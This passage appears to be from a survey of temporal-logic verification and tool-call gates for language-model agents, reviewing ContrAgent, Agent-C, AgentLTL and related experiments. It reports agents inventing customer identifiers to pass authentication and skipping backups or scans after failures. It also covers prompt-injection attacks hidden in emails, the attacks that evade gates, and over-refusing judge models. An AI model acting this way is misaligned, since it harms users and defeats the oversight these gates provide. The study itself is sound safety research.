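If an object approaches head-on while the aircraft is making a routine turn near an aerodrome without special instructions, the first formula requires the belief that the second forbids. Both formulas can hold only if the agent never has all the beliefs that describe this situation at once, perhaps because it stops treating a turn as navigation when it has to avoid a collision. AJPF verified both formulas in a simulated environment, so the program must prevent that combination of beliefs there. According to the article, verification can reveal inconsistencies in the rules themselves, and a designer would want to know about this one before writing the program.

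The method needs a program whose beliefs and intentions a tool can read. A language model has no explicit list of these. It can generate text describing its beliefs, but that text may not match whatever determines its next action. Later work has therefore mostly checked the code around the language model instead of the agent's reasons.

### Thirty requirements and no model checker

The framework that Allegrini and colleagues published in October 2025 has two parts. A host agent receives a user's request, has a language model split it into sub-tasks with dependencies between them, and passes these to tools or other agents. The task lifecycle describes what can happen to one sub-task. The host agent has 16 properties, of which six are classed as liveness, five as safety, two as fairness, two as reachability and one as completeness. The lifecycle has 14, of which six are liveness, five are safety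 and three restrict single steps. With shortened names, one of each main kind is:

| Kind | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | AG(invoke → validated) | The host agent calls a tool or another agent only if it has passed validation |
| Liveness | AG(created → AF(completed ∨ error ∨ canceled)) | Every sub-task eventually ends |
| Fairness | AG(call → AF response) | Every call to another agent eventually gets a response |

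The fairness formula is itself a liveness property. The host agent can't make it true without a timeout, because the response comes from somebody else's system.

The paper reports no model-checker run. Its case study explains which formulas would protect which component against an attacker, and its conclusion leaves checking for violations to future work. Even a check by hand finds problems. A sub-task can fail, enter RETRY SCHEDULED, be sent out again, start and fail again. None of the listed states counts the attempts, so the sub-task can repeat this loop forever, as in model A. The accompanying text mentions that retries can be exhausted, but "every sub-task eventually ends" can be true only if the model includes that limit.

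The formulas also conflict with each other, for example when a plan has the sub-tasks "calculate the risk" and then "invest the money", and the first ends in ERROR.

1. One formula keeps a sub-task in ERROR permanently, so the risk calculation never completes.
2. Another allows the host agent to invoke a sub-task only when everything it depends on has completed, so the investment never starts.
3. A third requires that the host agent eventually invokes every sub-task in the plan.

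No run on which the risk calculation ends in ERROR can satisfy all three formulas, so they rule out the failures that the ERROR state is meant to represent. Weakening the third to "eventually invokes or cancels every sub-task" would fix this. A model checker would have reported the conflict when given any plan with two dependent sub-tasks and a possible failure, which is a good reason to run one even on a framework that nobody has implemented.

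### A language model that may output anything

Neither part of that framework describes what the language model will output. *AgentVerify*, a preprint posted in April 2026, proposes to treat the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle", which means that the verification model allows every possible output wherever the agent calls the language model. The surrounding code, called the orchestration layer, determines what each output leads to. The preprint supplies 23 LTL templates: six for memory, seven for tools, five for calls to outside services and five for dealings with people. One requires prior approval for high-risk tools, and another requires that every request to an outside service gets a response.

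A small refund agent shows what this treatment can prove.

| State | Language model's output | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| open | chat | open |
| open | ask for approval | open, approved |
| open | refund | open (the code blocks the call) |
| approved | chat | approved |
| approved | refund | refunded |
| refunded | anything | refunded |

"No refund before approval" holds here because the only transition into "refunded" is from "approved". It holds even for unseen outputs, including those of a model that follows malicious instructions hidden in a customer's email. The oracle version includes every run of the real agent and many more, so any LTL property that holds for the oracle version also holds for the real agent.

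The liveness property "after approval, a refund eventually follows" fails because the language model may chat forever. A real model would probably issue the refund, but the proof can't rely on this because it treats the model as an oracle and ignores what is known about how it tends to behave. Most liveness claims about language-model agents fail in the same way, because they depend on the model eventually making a sensible choice.

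A model that has chatted for fifty turns may well continue, so it is safer to have the code hand over to a person, as in model B, than to rule out the endless chat with a fairness assumption. The code could hand over after 20 outputs without a refund, for example. Because the code enforces this limit, "after approval, a refund or a hand-over eventually follows" is true whatever the model outputs, provided that each call to the model returns.

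Claims about what is possible err in the opposite direction. In the table, a refund remains possible from every state because the model might request approval and the person might agree, but a real model may never request it. Under this treatment, AG EF refunded shows that the code always allows a path to a refund, but doesn't show that the agent will ever take one.

As with a shield, the safety argument depends on a complete list of the consequences of the agent's actions. If one of the agent's tools is a command line, the model must include every effect that running a command could have under the agent's permissions.

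### What AgentVerify tested

The experiments in *AgentVerify* recorded traces of an agent built on GPT-4-turbo, an old model by 2026, in 15 synthetic scenarios, then checked those traces. This is equivalent to running a monitor offline. Because the experiments didn't explore all the outputs of an oracle, they provide no evidence about outputs that the model didn't happen to produce.

The full-trace checker scored 86.67% (13 of 15 scenarios). Checking simple conditions before and after each action, with no temporal reasoning, scored 80% (12 of 15). According to the preprint, this one-scenario difference isn't statistically significant. The runtime LTL monitor scored 6.67%, compared with 46.67% for hand-written rules without temporal logic. The preprint's explanation is that the violations extended over more steps than the monitor's time limit covered.

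Some of the preprint's figures are hard to reconcile. It reports that the full-trace checker scored 95.33% on the easy scenarios and 78.00% on the hard ones. There are eight easy and seven hard scenarios, each repeated three times, and no whole number of correct results gives either percentage. The preprint defines the score as the mean of precision and recall, which could produce other values. But in its main results, the score and the rate of missed violations always add up to 100%, as they would if the score were the share of violations found.

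One template also does not match the scenario that tests it. The template's description is "Delete never followed by email". In the scenario, a user asks the agent to delete a file and then email a summary, and the stated violation is that nobody approved the email between the two steps. Read literally, the template forbids the task even with approval.

Reviewers would normally question such discrepancies, but the preprint's page shows no sign that it has been reviewed. The oracle treatment doesn't depend on these numbers, since its soundness for safety follows from the argument about runs. The numbers are weak evidence that temporal formulas catch more violations than simpler checks.

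### Checking workflow graphs exhaustively

Many developers build agents as explicit graphs, in which nodes are calls to language models, tools or people and edges are the permitted steps. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts these graphs automatically from four development frameworks, including LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit, so developers don't have to model the agent by hand, which is one source of mistakes. It then runs six structural checks, such as whether the agent can get stuck at a node, and checks temporal rules such as "a human review must occur between these two sensitive actions". When a structural check fails, the tool returns a path that shows the defect.

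The temporal rules cover only the safety fragment of LTL. This limit suits a graph in which the language model may take any branch, because safety rules are the ones that carry over from the graph to the agent's actual runs. It also keeps the checks fast, with graphs of up to 5,000 nodes taking less than a second.

The August 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that of 18 model-checked workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a rule that required human approval. The evaluators picked the workflows by hand, so the percentages don't estimate how common these faults are in real deployments.

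*Lean4Agent* (2026) questions the value of structural checks, arguing that current language models seldom make structural mistakes and that a well-formed graph is only a limited guarantee that its steps do the right thing. This seems fair for dead ends but less convincing for missing approvals, because a graph without an approval step can still be well formed. Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli (2026), in *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks*, take another structural approach, with twelve rules about which building blocks of a workflow fit together. Their test set includes 48 workflows with known flaws and 168 variants that keep a workflow's logic but change the shape of its graph. The variants are useful because a verdict shouldn't depend on how the graph is drawn.

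Testing the same kind of rule on observed runs gives very different assurance. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) added temporal assertions to a demonstration system with a weather agent, a greeting agent and a farewell agent. One assertion requires that after control passes to the greeting agent, the next tool call delivers the greeting and the one after that returns control to the weather agent. Ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three roles produced no violations, but there were violations in some of the ten runs that used a small Llama model for the greeting and farewell agents.

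Ten clean runs don't rule out a high failure rate. A system that breaks the rule on a quarter of its runs would still produce ten clean ones about 6% of the time. The small model's failures show that the framework didn't prevent the wrong order, so the larger model's correct behaviour depended on the model and its instructions. Before the first run, a model checker that allowed the greeting agent to make any available tool call would have reported that the wrong order was possible. The designer could then have chosen between adding code that enforces the order and relying on the better model.

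The exhaustive checks have so far covered only small designs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that none of its included studies demonstrates model checking at the scale of realistic long tasks, such as repairing software, where a plan may have hundreds of actions. The fast check on 5,000 nodes doesn't show that model checking scales to such tasks, because a workflow node records only where the agent is. When rules also depend on other facts, such as which files the agent has read, the checker must track those facts too, and the number of states grows as it usually does in model checking.

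### Reports from industry

Amazon has used automated proof on its own infrastructure for about ten years and now wants to apply the same methods to agents. Byron Cook, the vice president who leads this work, described the plan to Werner Vogels in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*. Cook says that the definition of good and bad behaviour is a specification, "often a temporal specification", and gives the example that calls to two procedures, p and q, should strictly alternate.

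This rule forbids two calls to p without a call to q in between, and two calls to q without a call to p in between. That is a safety property. The rule leaves open whether a call to q must follow the last call to p. If it must, the rule also has a liveness part, and an agent that stops after calling p violates it.

In Cook's banking example, a bank's agents should not share information between its consumer and investment wings, but what "share" means is left open. If it means "send a message", this is an ordinary safety property. If it means that nothing in one wing may influence what the other wing does, checking it requires comparing runs, as in the earlier medical flag example, and no LTL formula about single runs can express it.

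The interview is Amazon's account of its own work and products. It lists results for the company's authorization engine, cryptography and networking, and says the company can apply its existing tools to code that agents have changed. It gives no model or result for agents' behaviour over time, and no formula for it beyond the one-line example. So it is evidence that a large company considers temporal specifications useful for agents, but it doesn't show how well they work. Cook says the main difficulties include scaling and getting groups of people to agree on what their rules mean.

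The developers of the mCRL2 toolset have worked longer on communicating systems, though not on language-model agents. Groote and de Vink recall that they first expected formulas to be naturally small, but ended up writing formulas hundreds of lines long for real systems. The formulas for an agent's requirements may well grow just as long, and a specification of that size can itself contain mistakes.

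Models can also be wrong. In the 1990s, the developers' group wrote a 169-page model of the KidCom, a handheld device for children to exchange messages by infrared. When they used the model to test the real software, they found deadlocks in the model itself. This surprised them, because they had tacitly assumed that anything written formally would be correct. They learned to write the model and the requirements separately and compare them, since a mistake in one usually makes it disagree with the other.

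The researchers' best example of a missed liveness failure comes from a protocol in Andrew Tanenbaum's standard textbook on computer networks. The protocol transmits a batch of messages, waits for acknowledgements and resends any that seem lost. While modelling it, the researchers noticed that if one acknowledgement went missing at the wrong moment, and no data was travelling in the other direction, the sender could resend the same data forever without getting an acknowledgement. Tanenbaum hadn't known about the fault, and argued that it couldn't be important because nobody had noticed it in a decade of implementations.

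That argument is a poor one for agents too. A user of the faulty protocol would see the connection stall occasionally for no apparent reason, and would probably blame the network. An agent that keeps repeating a request because it missed the confirmation would look much the same, and its log would be full of activity. Modelling found the fault because a model includes the rare loss as a possible step like any other.

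### From the model to the deployed agent

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) present an ambitious proposal for using such proofs to make powerful AI systems safe. They combine a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability instead of a certainty. They want proofs mainly because tests can't establish how a capable system will behave in situations nobody has tried.

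Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about systems of symbols, not the real world. He argued that the threats people worry about most involve biology and society, which are too complex to model precisely, and that nobody could measure the initial conditions such a model would need. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a related argument in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

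Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The two sides are closer on the central point than the titles suggest. The original framework claims its guarantees only relative to a world model, so the dispute is about whether anyone can build world models good enough for the uses that matter.

The case studies suggest that this depends on the requirement. The refund agent's model doesn't describe customers, money or the language model's reasoning. It doesn't need to, because it allows all of them to do anything within the code's limits. An inaccurate model can still be safe to rely on if it includes every behaviour of the real system. Dickson's objection therefore has little force against "no refund before approval" if the code really enforces those limits.

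This objection is much stronger against a requirement such as "the agent's advice never harms a patient". Nobody can list every way advice might cause harm. If the modeller allows any consequence at all, the requirement fails for every agent that gives advice. To prove anything, the modeller has to exclude some consequences as impossible or unlikely, and those exclusions are claims about medicine that no model checker can test.

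In 2013, Fisher and colleagues took a middle position. They accepted that nobody can prove what an action will do in the real world, so they verified the agent's decision instead. This avoids the objection but gives a weaker result, because a rescue robot that never knowingly abandons anyone can still leave people behind. Users will care about both what the robot decides and whether people are left behind.

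An environment assumption can also fail because someone misconfigures the environment. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. Someone had misconfigured the test environments. There are no reports that a temporal specification was in use. But a formal model of the intended test design would have no step that leads out of the test environment. In that formal model, "the agent never affects an outside system" would be true whatever the agent did, and a model checker would confirm it. Even with a correct formula and algorithm, the guarantee would not apply to an environment that was configured differently.

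As a precaution, designers can list the environment assumptions next to the proof and monitor them where possible. A program outside the agent's control can detect or block connections that leave the test network. Monitoring the assumption that every outside call eventually gets a response requires a deadline, and the designer should specify what the agent does when the deadline passes.

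## Experiments that enforce temporal rules on language-model agents

Rules about refunds or customer records usually depend on earlier events in the session as well as the current action, whereas a program that blocks connections leaving a test network can check each action on its own. Since late 2025, several research groups have built gates that enforce these history-dependent rules on the tool calls of language-model agents, and measured how well the agents still do their work.

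### How a gate decides on a tool call

The gate sits between the language model and its tools and keeps a trace of past calls, with their arguments and results. When the model proposes a call, short programs test the atomic propositions, such as "the tool is refund" or "the amount is at most 42 dollars". These tests don't use a language model, so the same call after the same history always gets the same verdict. The gate then advances a temporal formula by one step. If no continuation of the trace could satisfy the formula, the gate blocks the call and returns the reason to the model.

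Xiao and colleagues, whose gate is called ContrAgent, illustrate this with a refund rule. Approval must come before any refund, and no refund may exceed 42 dollars:

$$(\neg \mathit{refund}\;\mathbf{U}\;\mathit{approved})\wedge\mathbf{G}(\mathit{refund}\rightarrow \mathit{amount}\le 42)$$

ContrAgent stores the part of the formula that the agent still has to satisfy and rewrites it after each call. Here is how that works on four calls:

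| Proposed call | What would remain of the formula | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 30 dollars | false, since no approval has come | block |
| Ask the manager (answer: yes) | G(refund → amount ≤ 42) | allow |
| Refund 30 dollars | G(refund → amount ≤ 42) | allow |
| Refund 50 dollars | false, since 50 is more than 42 | block |

After blocking a call, the gate removes it from the trace and restores the earlier formula, so the agent can try something else. The gate also tells the model which rule applied and, where possible, which step is missing, such as checking the policy first. In this version, "approved" depends on the manager's answer, which the gate reads from the tool's result. If the manager says no, the whole formula remains and refunds stay blocked.

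Because the rule limits each refund but not the total, an agent barred from making a 50-dollar refund can refund 25 dollars twice. ContrAgent can keep running totals, so a designer who anticipates this can forbid it.

### Checking calls while the model writes them

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call as part of text generation. Its rules specify what must happen before or after a call. For example, the agent may open an order only if it has successfully looked up the customer by email and that customer owns the order. Agent-C checks ownership in the shop's database.

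Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into first-order logic and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula about numbers, text and similar data. The solver looks for any continuation of the trace, starting with the proposed call, that satisfies all the rules. If it finds none, Agent-C deletes the call and makes the model write another. Commercial models don't expose the probabilities needed to do this, so Agent-C requests a completely new answer from them instead.

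Checking all the rules together can catch problems that separate checks miss. Suppose a receipt must follow every refund, and the agent may not send receipts after closing an account. A refund after the closure doesn't immediately break either rule, but nothing the agent does next can satisfy both. Agent-C would reject the refund. ContrAgent checks each rule separately, so it would allow the refund and later block the receipt. Combining the rules into one formula might not help, because ContrAgent, like the syntax-driven monitors described earlier, can detect a violation too late to block the call.

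Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. They compared it with an agent with no gate, with AgentSpec, which uses event rules, and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the written policy. In this table, "Completed" means the agent finished the task and followed the rules.

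| Model | Gate | Retail: followed rules | Retail: completed | Airline: followed rules | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
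| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

Agent-C enforces the same policy that the experiment scores, so a correct implementation guarantees the 100% figures. The completion figures are more informative because they show that a gate can help an agent finish its task, at least when the gate makes the agent look for a permitted alternative. The gain is large for the weaker model and small for the stronger ones. For Claude on the airline tasks, it is less than one task in 50.

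In 17 further retail tasks, the simulated customer wanted something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful sequence in five of them without a gate and in none with Agent-C. The main drawback of Agent-C was the added time. An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without a gate.

Two versions of the abstract for *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* give different completion rates. The version on the ICLR conference's page gives a rise from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude, which matches the results above if you pool the retail and airline tasks. The other version gives 71.8% and 75.2%, which don't match the pooled results.

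The grounding has a more important weakness. Some of the benchmark's rules require the customer's explicit consent, and the experiment added a tool that only records this consent in the trace. A rule that relies on this tool checks only that the agent recorded an approval, so an agent that records one without asking the customer would pass.

### Event rules and forecasts

A rule in AgentSpec, by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, consists of a triggering event, conditions to test at that moment, and a response. A refund rule would fire when the agent proposes a refund, test for approval and the amount, and stop the call if either test failed. Such a rule is easy to read and can enforce "approval first" just as a temporal formula can. Missing actions are harder to handle. If the agent never sends a promised confirmation, no event triggers a rule unless the designer also attaches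 a rule to the end of the session.

Kamath and colleagues say AgentSpec scored lower partly because it cannot express conditions on the tools' stored data, such as who owns an order. They wrote the AgentSpec rules for the comparison themselves, and specialists in AgentSpec might have written better ones.

ProbGuard, from some of the same researchers, learns a probabilistic model of the agent's behavior, estimates the risk that the current run will end in a violation, and intervenes when that risk exceeds a threshold. Suppose 30% of earlier runs with an angry customer and no approval ended in an unapproved refund. With a threshold of 20%, ProbGuard would intervene in such a run before the agent proposed a refund.

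Forecasting violations is usually unnecessary for refunds, because a gate can block the forbidden call when the agent makes it. Forecasts make more sense where no single action is the violation, such as when a vehicle is already moving too fast to stop. But acting on forecasts will interrupt some runs that would have gone well, and the forecasts depend on data about the agent's past behaviour, which may not include rare but dangerous events.

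### One formula to measure, enforce and train

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adds "for every" and "there is" to LTL, so that one rule can cover every file an agent has opened. Each rule has a weight, and an agent's compliance score is the weighted share of rules that its run satisfies. This score can also serve as a reward in training. Before each call, a gate can check the same rules, limited to those that a finite run can refute.

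The tests used twelve procedures, such as loops and branches, and synthetic arithmetic tools with names like "tool_a". Seven models each made 360 runs in each of three settings. The baseline had no gate. In "block and warn", the gate blocked a call that violated a rule, but let it through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. In "soft block", the gate ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

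| Model | No gate | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block and warn raised the score for five of the seven models. The average rose from 0.76 to 0.85, while soft block left it at 0.75. By these figures, soft block was the worst setting for three models, although the paper's text reports four. Stricter enforcement can lower the compliance score because the score also counts required steps, which a run can't complete once the gate has ended it.

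High compliance didn't always mean a correct answer. Without a gate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a compliance score of 0.735 and answered 94% of tasks correctly, while Qwen3-Next had a compliance score of 0.874 and answered only 43% correctly. For every model, the rules about the overall order of calls had the lowest pass rate.

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B with a reward weighted half on compliance, a quarter on correctness and a quarter on similarity to a reference run. On two procedures not used in training, its accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and its compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. Gains were similar on procedures from training with unfamiliar tool names, which suggests that the model learned more than a fixed list of calls. But because the reward had three parts, the gains can't be attributed to the formula alone, and the tests involved only one small model.

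The printed definition of the language is flawed because it makes a proposition such as "the agent called cite" true at every point of a run if the call occurs anywhere in it. The formula G(search → F cite) is supposed to require a citation after every search, but a run that cites first and searches afterwards also satisfies it. The benchmark mostly avoids this problem because its ordering rules compare the positions of calls directly.

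### ContrAgent on written procedures

SOPBench tests whether agents follow standard operating procedures in seven settings, including a bank, a hotel and a library. Each task is a request for something the procedure either permits or forbids. The success rate is the share of permitted requests that the agent completes, and the safety rate is the share of forbidden requests for which the forbidden result doesn't happen. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks per setting with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

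| Condition | Mean success | Mean safety |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure, no gate | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent reached 98% safety and the unguarded agent 32%, but the unguarded agent had not been told the rules. The agent with the procedure in its prompt is a fairer comparison, and it reached 94%. ContrAgent's main advantage over that agent is that it completes more of the permitted requests. The prompted agent often refused them, and for procedures with ten or more constraints it completed only 18%, while ContrAgent completed all of them.

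Safety also depended less on the model under the gate than under prompting. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell to 45% under prompting but stayed at 98% under ContrAgent. ContrAgent's success rate still fell from 90% to 68%, because the gate blocks wrong calls without supplying the right ones.

The judge's 24% success rate fits the Agent-C experiments, where all three Qwen models completed fewer retail tasks with DynaGuard than with no gate. Language-model judges can be safe simply because they refuse too much. Two of the three ContrAgent researchers work at Sponsio Labs, which makes the software ContrAgent developed from, so an independent test would be valuable.

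### Obligations still open when the session ends

A gate can't block an omission, such as a required confirmation that never follows a refund. The three systems handle such unmet obligations differently when the session ends.

Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only when they score the finished run. Agent-C checks whether stopping now would satisfy all the rules and, if not, ends the session with an error status. Its proof of compliance covers only sessions that end without this error. ContrAgent lists the open obligations and prompts the agent to meet them. If the agent still doesn't meet one, that rule counts as failed.

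ContrAgent can do more to enforce short obligations. If a rule requires a particular tool immediately after some event, the gate rejects every other call until the agent uses that tool. The gate still can't force the agent to act, because the agent can end the session instead.

Because of the reminder, the exact form of a formula matters. The refund rule in the first example contains ¬refund U approved, which requires that approval eventually comes, even if nobody wants a refund. At the end of a session about opening hours, ContrAgent would remind the agent to obtain an approval that no one needs. The intended rule is usually (¬refund U approved) ∨ G ¬refund, which also holds if no refund ever happens. Xiao and colleagues use this form elsewhere for a similar rule.

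### Correct outcomes by forbidden routes

ContrAgent can also grade recorded runs. Xiao and colleagues applied 37 rules to 4,464 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that scores only the outcome. They considered a task reliably solved if the agent succeeded in all four attempts, then counted how many of these tasks it solved without breaking a rule in any attempt.

Claude 3.7, now an old model, reliably solved none of the tasks when it also had to follow every rule. Judged by outcomes alone, it reliably solved 60% of retail, 36% of airline and 25% of telecom tasks. Nearly all of its successful runs broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which Sharma and colleagues had also found. With that rule excluded, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. This formatting rule therefore accounted for almost the whole gap in retail, while breaches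 of other rules also lowered the airline and telecom figures.

GPT-4.1-mini reliably solved 39% of retail tasks, but only 13% while following every rule. In telecom, o4-mini changed something before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful runs. This is a more serious fault than a message in the wrong turn, since the agent may be acting on a guess. A single percentage of "procedural violations" counts both faults together.

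### What blocking costs the task

The Agent-C and ContrAgent results suggest that good gates do little harm to agents' performance, but Sah (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, found much less favourable results. The study ran GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks with three designs: ordinary tool calling, tool calling with a planner, and a version that also checked actions against the policy. The checks intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely.

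Agents seldom recovered after a block. GPT-OSS-20B recovered in 21% of cases on simpler tasks, and the rate was close to zero on complex retail tasks. Many of the completed tasks were unsafe because the model had invented a customer's identifier to get past authentication. The checks also made conversations longer and required more computation, which Sah calls the "verifier tax".

A low rate of safe completion under a gate doesn't show that the gate caused it, because τ-bench tasks are hard for small models even without one. In the experiments by Kamath and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, which is about the size of GLM-4-9B, completed only 11% of retail and 12% of airline tasks within the rules when it had no gate. With Agent-C, the same model reached 42% and 39%, so a small model can do far better than 5% on τ-bench.

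ContrAgent's 90% likely differs from Sah's result partly because the studies measure success differently. Sah counts a run as successful only if the agent both finishes the task and obeys the rules. SOPBench measures success on permitted tasks and safety on forbidden ones. An agent that gives up after the gate blocks a forbidden task still scores full marks, so it never has to recover. The studies also used different models, which probably contributed to the gap, since ContrAgent's success rate fell by 22 points with a weaker model.

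Feedback probably matters too. ContrAgent's feedback can identify the missing step, and Agent-C makes the model retry immediately. In the AgentLTL tests, the same rules produced better compliance when the model could continue after a warning than when repeated violations ended the run. But feedback isn't always enough. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, ContrAgent's agent sometimes didn't retry after receiving feedback, although it was free to, and success fell from 90% to 83%.

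The last reason is that ContrAgent's rules for SOPBench came from the same written procedures that determine which tasks are forbidden, so they covered nearly everything the test scored. On a larger collection of recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the rules caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, they caught 55% of 95 unsafe runs. Making the most influential atomic proposition perfectly accurate raised the overall figure by only 0.3 percentage points, so the rules missed the other quarter because they were incomplete.

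Coverage also depends on what each rule tests. If "authenticated" only means that the agent called the authentication tool, an invented identifier may be enough to satisfy the rule. Agent-C's rule requires that the lookup succeeded and that the customer it found owns the order, so an invented identifier would fail unless it happened to be the right one.

No study has varied these factors one at a time. A useful experiment would run the same models on the same tasks under the same rules and change only what happens after an action is blocked.

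### How certain the evidence is

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* is a systematic review of 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement. It rates the certainty of its nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medical research. Two claims received "Moderate" and seven received "Very Low", the lowest rating. A "Very Low" rating means that further studies are likely to give substantially different figures. The review treats the verifier tax as its most consequential finding, but notes that it rests on a single unreplicated study.

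The review has weaknesses. One person did the original screening in May 2026, and the reviewers didn't keep the individual screening records. Their repeat search in September returned 37 records, including only 13 of the review's 38 studies. Three reviewers agreed well on which of the 37 qualified, but they unanimously rejected three studies that were already in the review and accepted ten that the first search should have found. The low ratings still seem justified, because most of the claims rest on one or two studies in narrow settings.

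AgentLTL and ContrAgent, which appeared after the original search, add evidence that gates can work with several models. Neither replicates Sah's study, because neither reports safe completion on τ-bench with a gate in place.

### What a gate on tool calls cannot establish

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on recorded attacks from AgentDojo, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or search result that the agent reads. Across 22 models, the gate would have reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these made the agent give the user a false or unwanted answer, and others only distracted it from its task. In the remaining 18%, every argument of the harmful call was a legitimate value, so the call broke no rule.

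Even 5.3% is an optimistic estimate for deployment, because the gate took its list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A deployed gate would have no reference solutions showing whom the user will want to email.

Rules about wording can only approximate meaning. Elkoussy and Perez asked models where certain functions were in a code repository, and required every name in an answer to appear in some tool result. Qwen3.5-9B satisfied this rule in about half of its runs, but most of those answers were wrong. When a stricter prompt told models to answer only from evidence, more runs satisfied the rule, mainly because more runs ended in refusals, which contain no names and so satisfy it automatically.

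A gate also can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote, or that somebody wrote incorrectly. One of ContrAgent's example rules says that after reading untrusted content, the agent must get confirmation before sending anything. The printed formula doesn't mention reading. It only forbids sending before the first confirmation, so an agent that gets one confirmation in the morning may read a malicious email in the afternoon and send whatever it asks for. The intended rule is

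$$\mathbf{G}\big(\mathit{read}\rightarrow((\neg \mathit{send}\;\mathbf{U}\;\mathit{confirm})\vee\mathbf{G}\neg \mathit{send})\big)$$

The gate would enforce either formula without error. How often people and language models make such mistakes when translating requirements is a separate question.

Finally, the gate depends on what the surrounding software reports. If one tool call runs a script that deletes files and sends messages, the trace may contain only one entry, "run script". ContrAgent can withhold a tool's result from the agent, but it can't undo what the tool has already done. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent halfway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state.

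## Experiments on agents that recover from failure

A gate can block a forbidden action, but it can't make an agent repair a failure. To learn about recovery, researchers have to break something and observe what the agent does next. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) broke the services that protect the user, such as backups and security scans.

### Repairs that leave out the protection

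In the tests, language-model agents edit files, upload files and query databases, and each task requires a protective step. The agent must keep a copy of a file before changing it, scan a file and check authorization before uploading it, or validate access before querying a database. When a protective service fails, the agent may retry, switch tools or replan. Another tool is acceptable if it protects equally well. For example, an ordinary copy command can replace the backup service as long as the agent makes the copy before the edit.

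Seven models (three from OpenAI's GPT-4 series, two from DeepSeek and two from Qwen) attempted each of 12 tasks three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 756 runs. Ma and colleagues judged the runs by the actual files, uploads and queries rather than by the agents' reports.

| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Protection missing | Protection lost after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
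| No injected failure | 251 | 33.5% | not applicable |
| Random failures | 247 | 37.2% | 9 runs (3.6%) |
| Failures of the protective service | 249 | 49.4% | 41 runs (16.5%) |

The last two rows differ partly because agents ran into failures at different rates. The first row shows that agents also omit protections when nothing is broken. GPT-4.1 mini never lost a protection after a failure, but in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted failures it had worked without protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with targeted failures.

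Of the 50 runs that lost protection after a failure, 39 still completed the task, so a score based on the outcome would have counted them as successes. A follow-up with four models and 1,296 runs varied what the failing service reported. Agents lost protection in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported a failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result, and 48 of 142 when the status was unknown. In 68 runs, agents continued without protection even after a verification tool correctly returned a negative result.

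### What must hold during the repair

Suppose a scan fails, the agent uploads the file unscanned, and the task is complete. If "ok" means that the task is complete, this run satisfies G(failure → F ok). An obvious improvement is G(failure → (safe U ok)), which requires the agent to stay safe until it has recovered. But U places no condition on "safe" at the point where "ok" becomes true. Here the unscanned upload is itself the step that completes the task, so the improved formula accepts the run too. The repair needs

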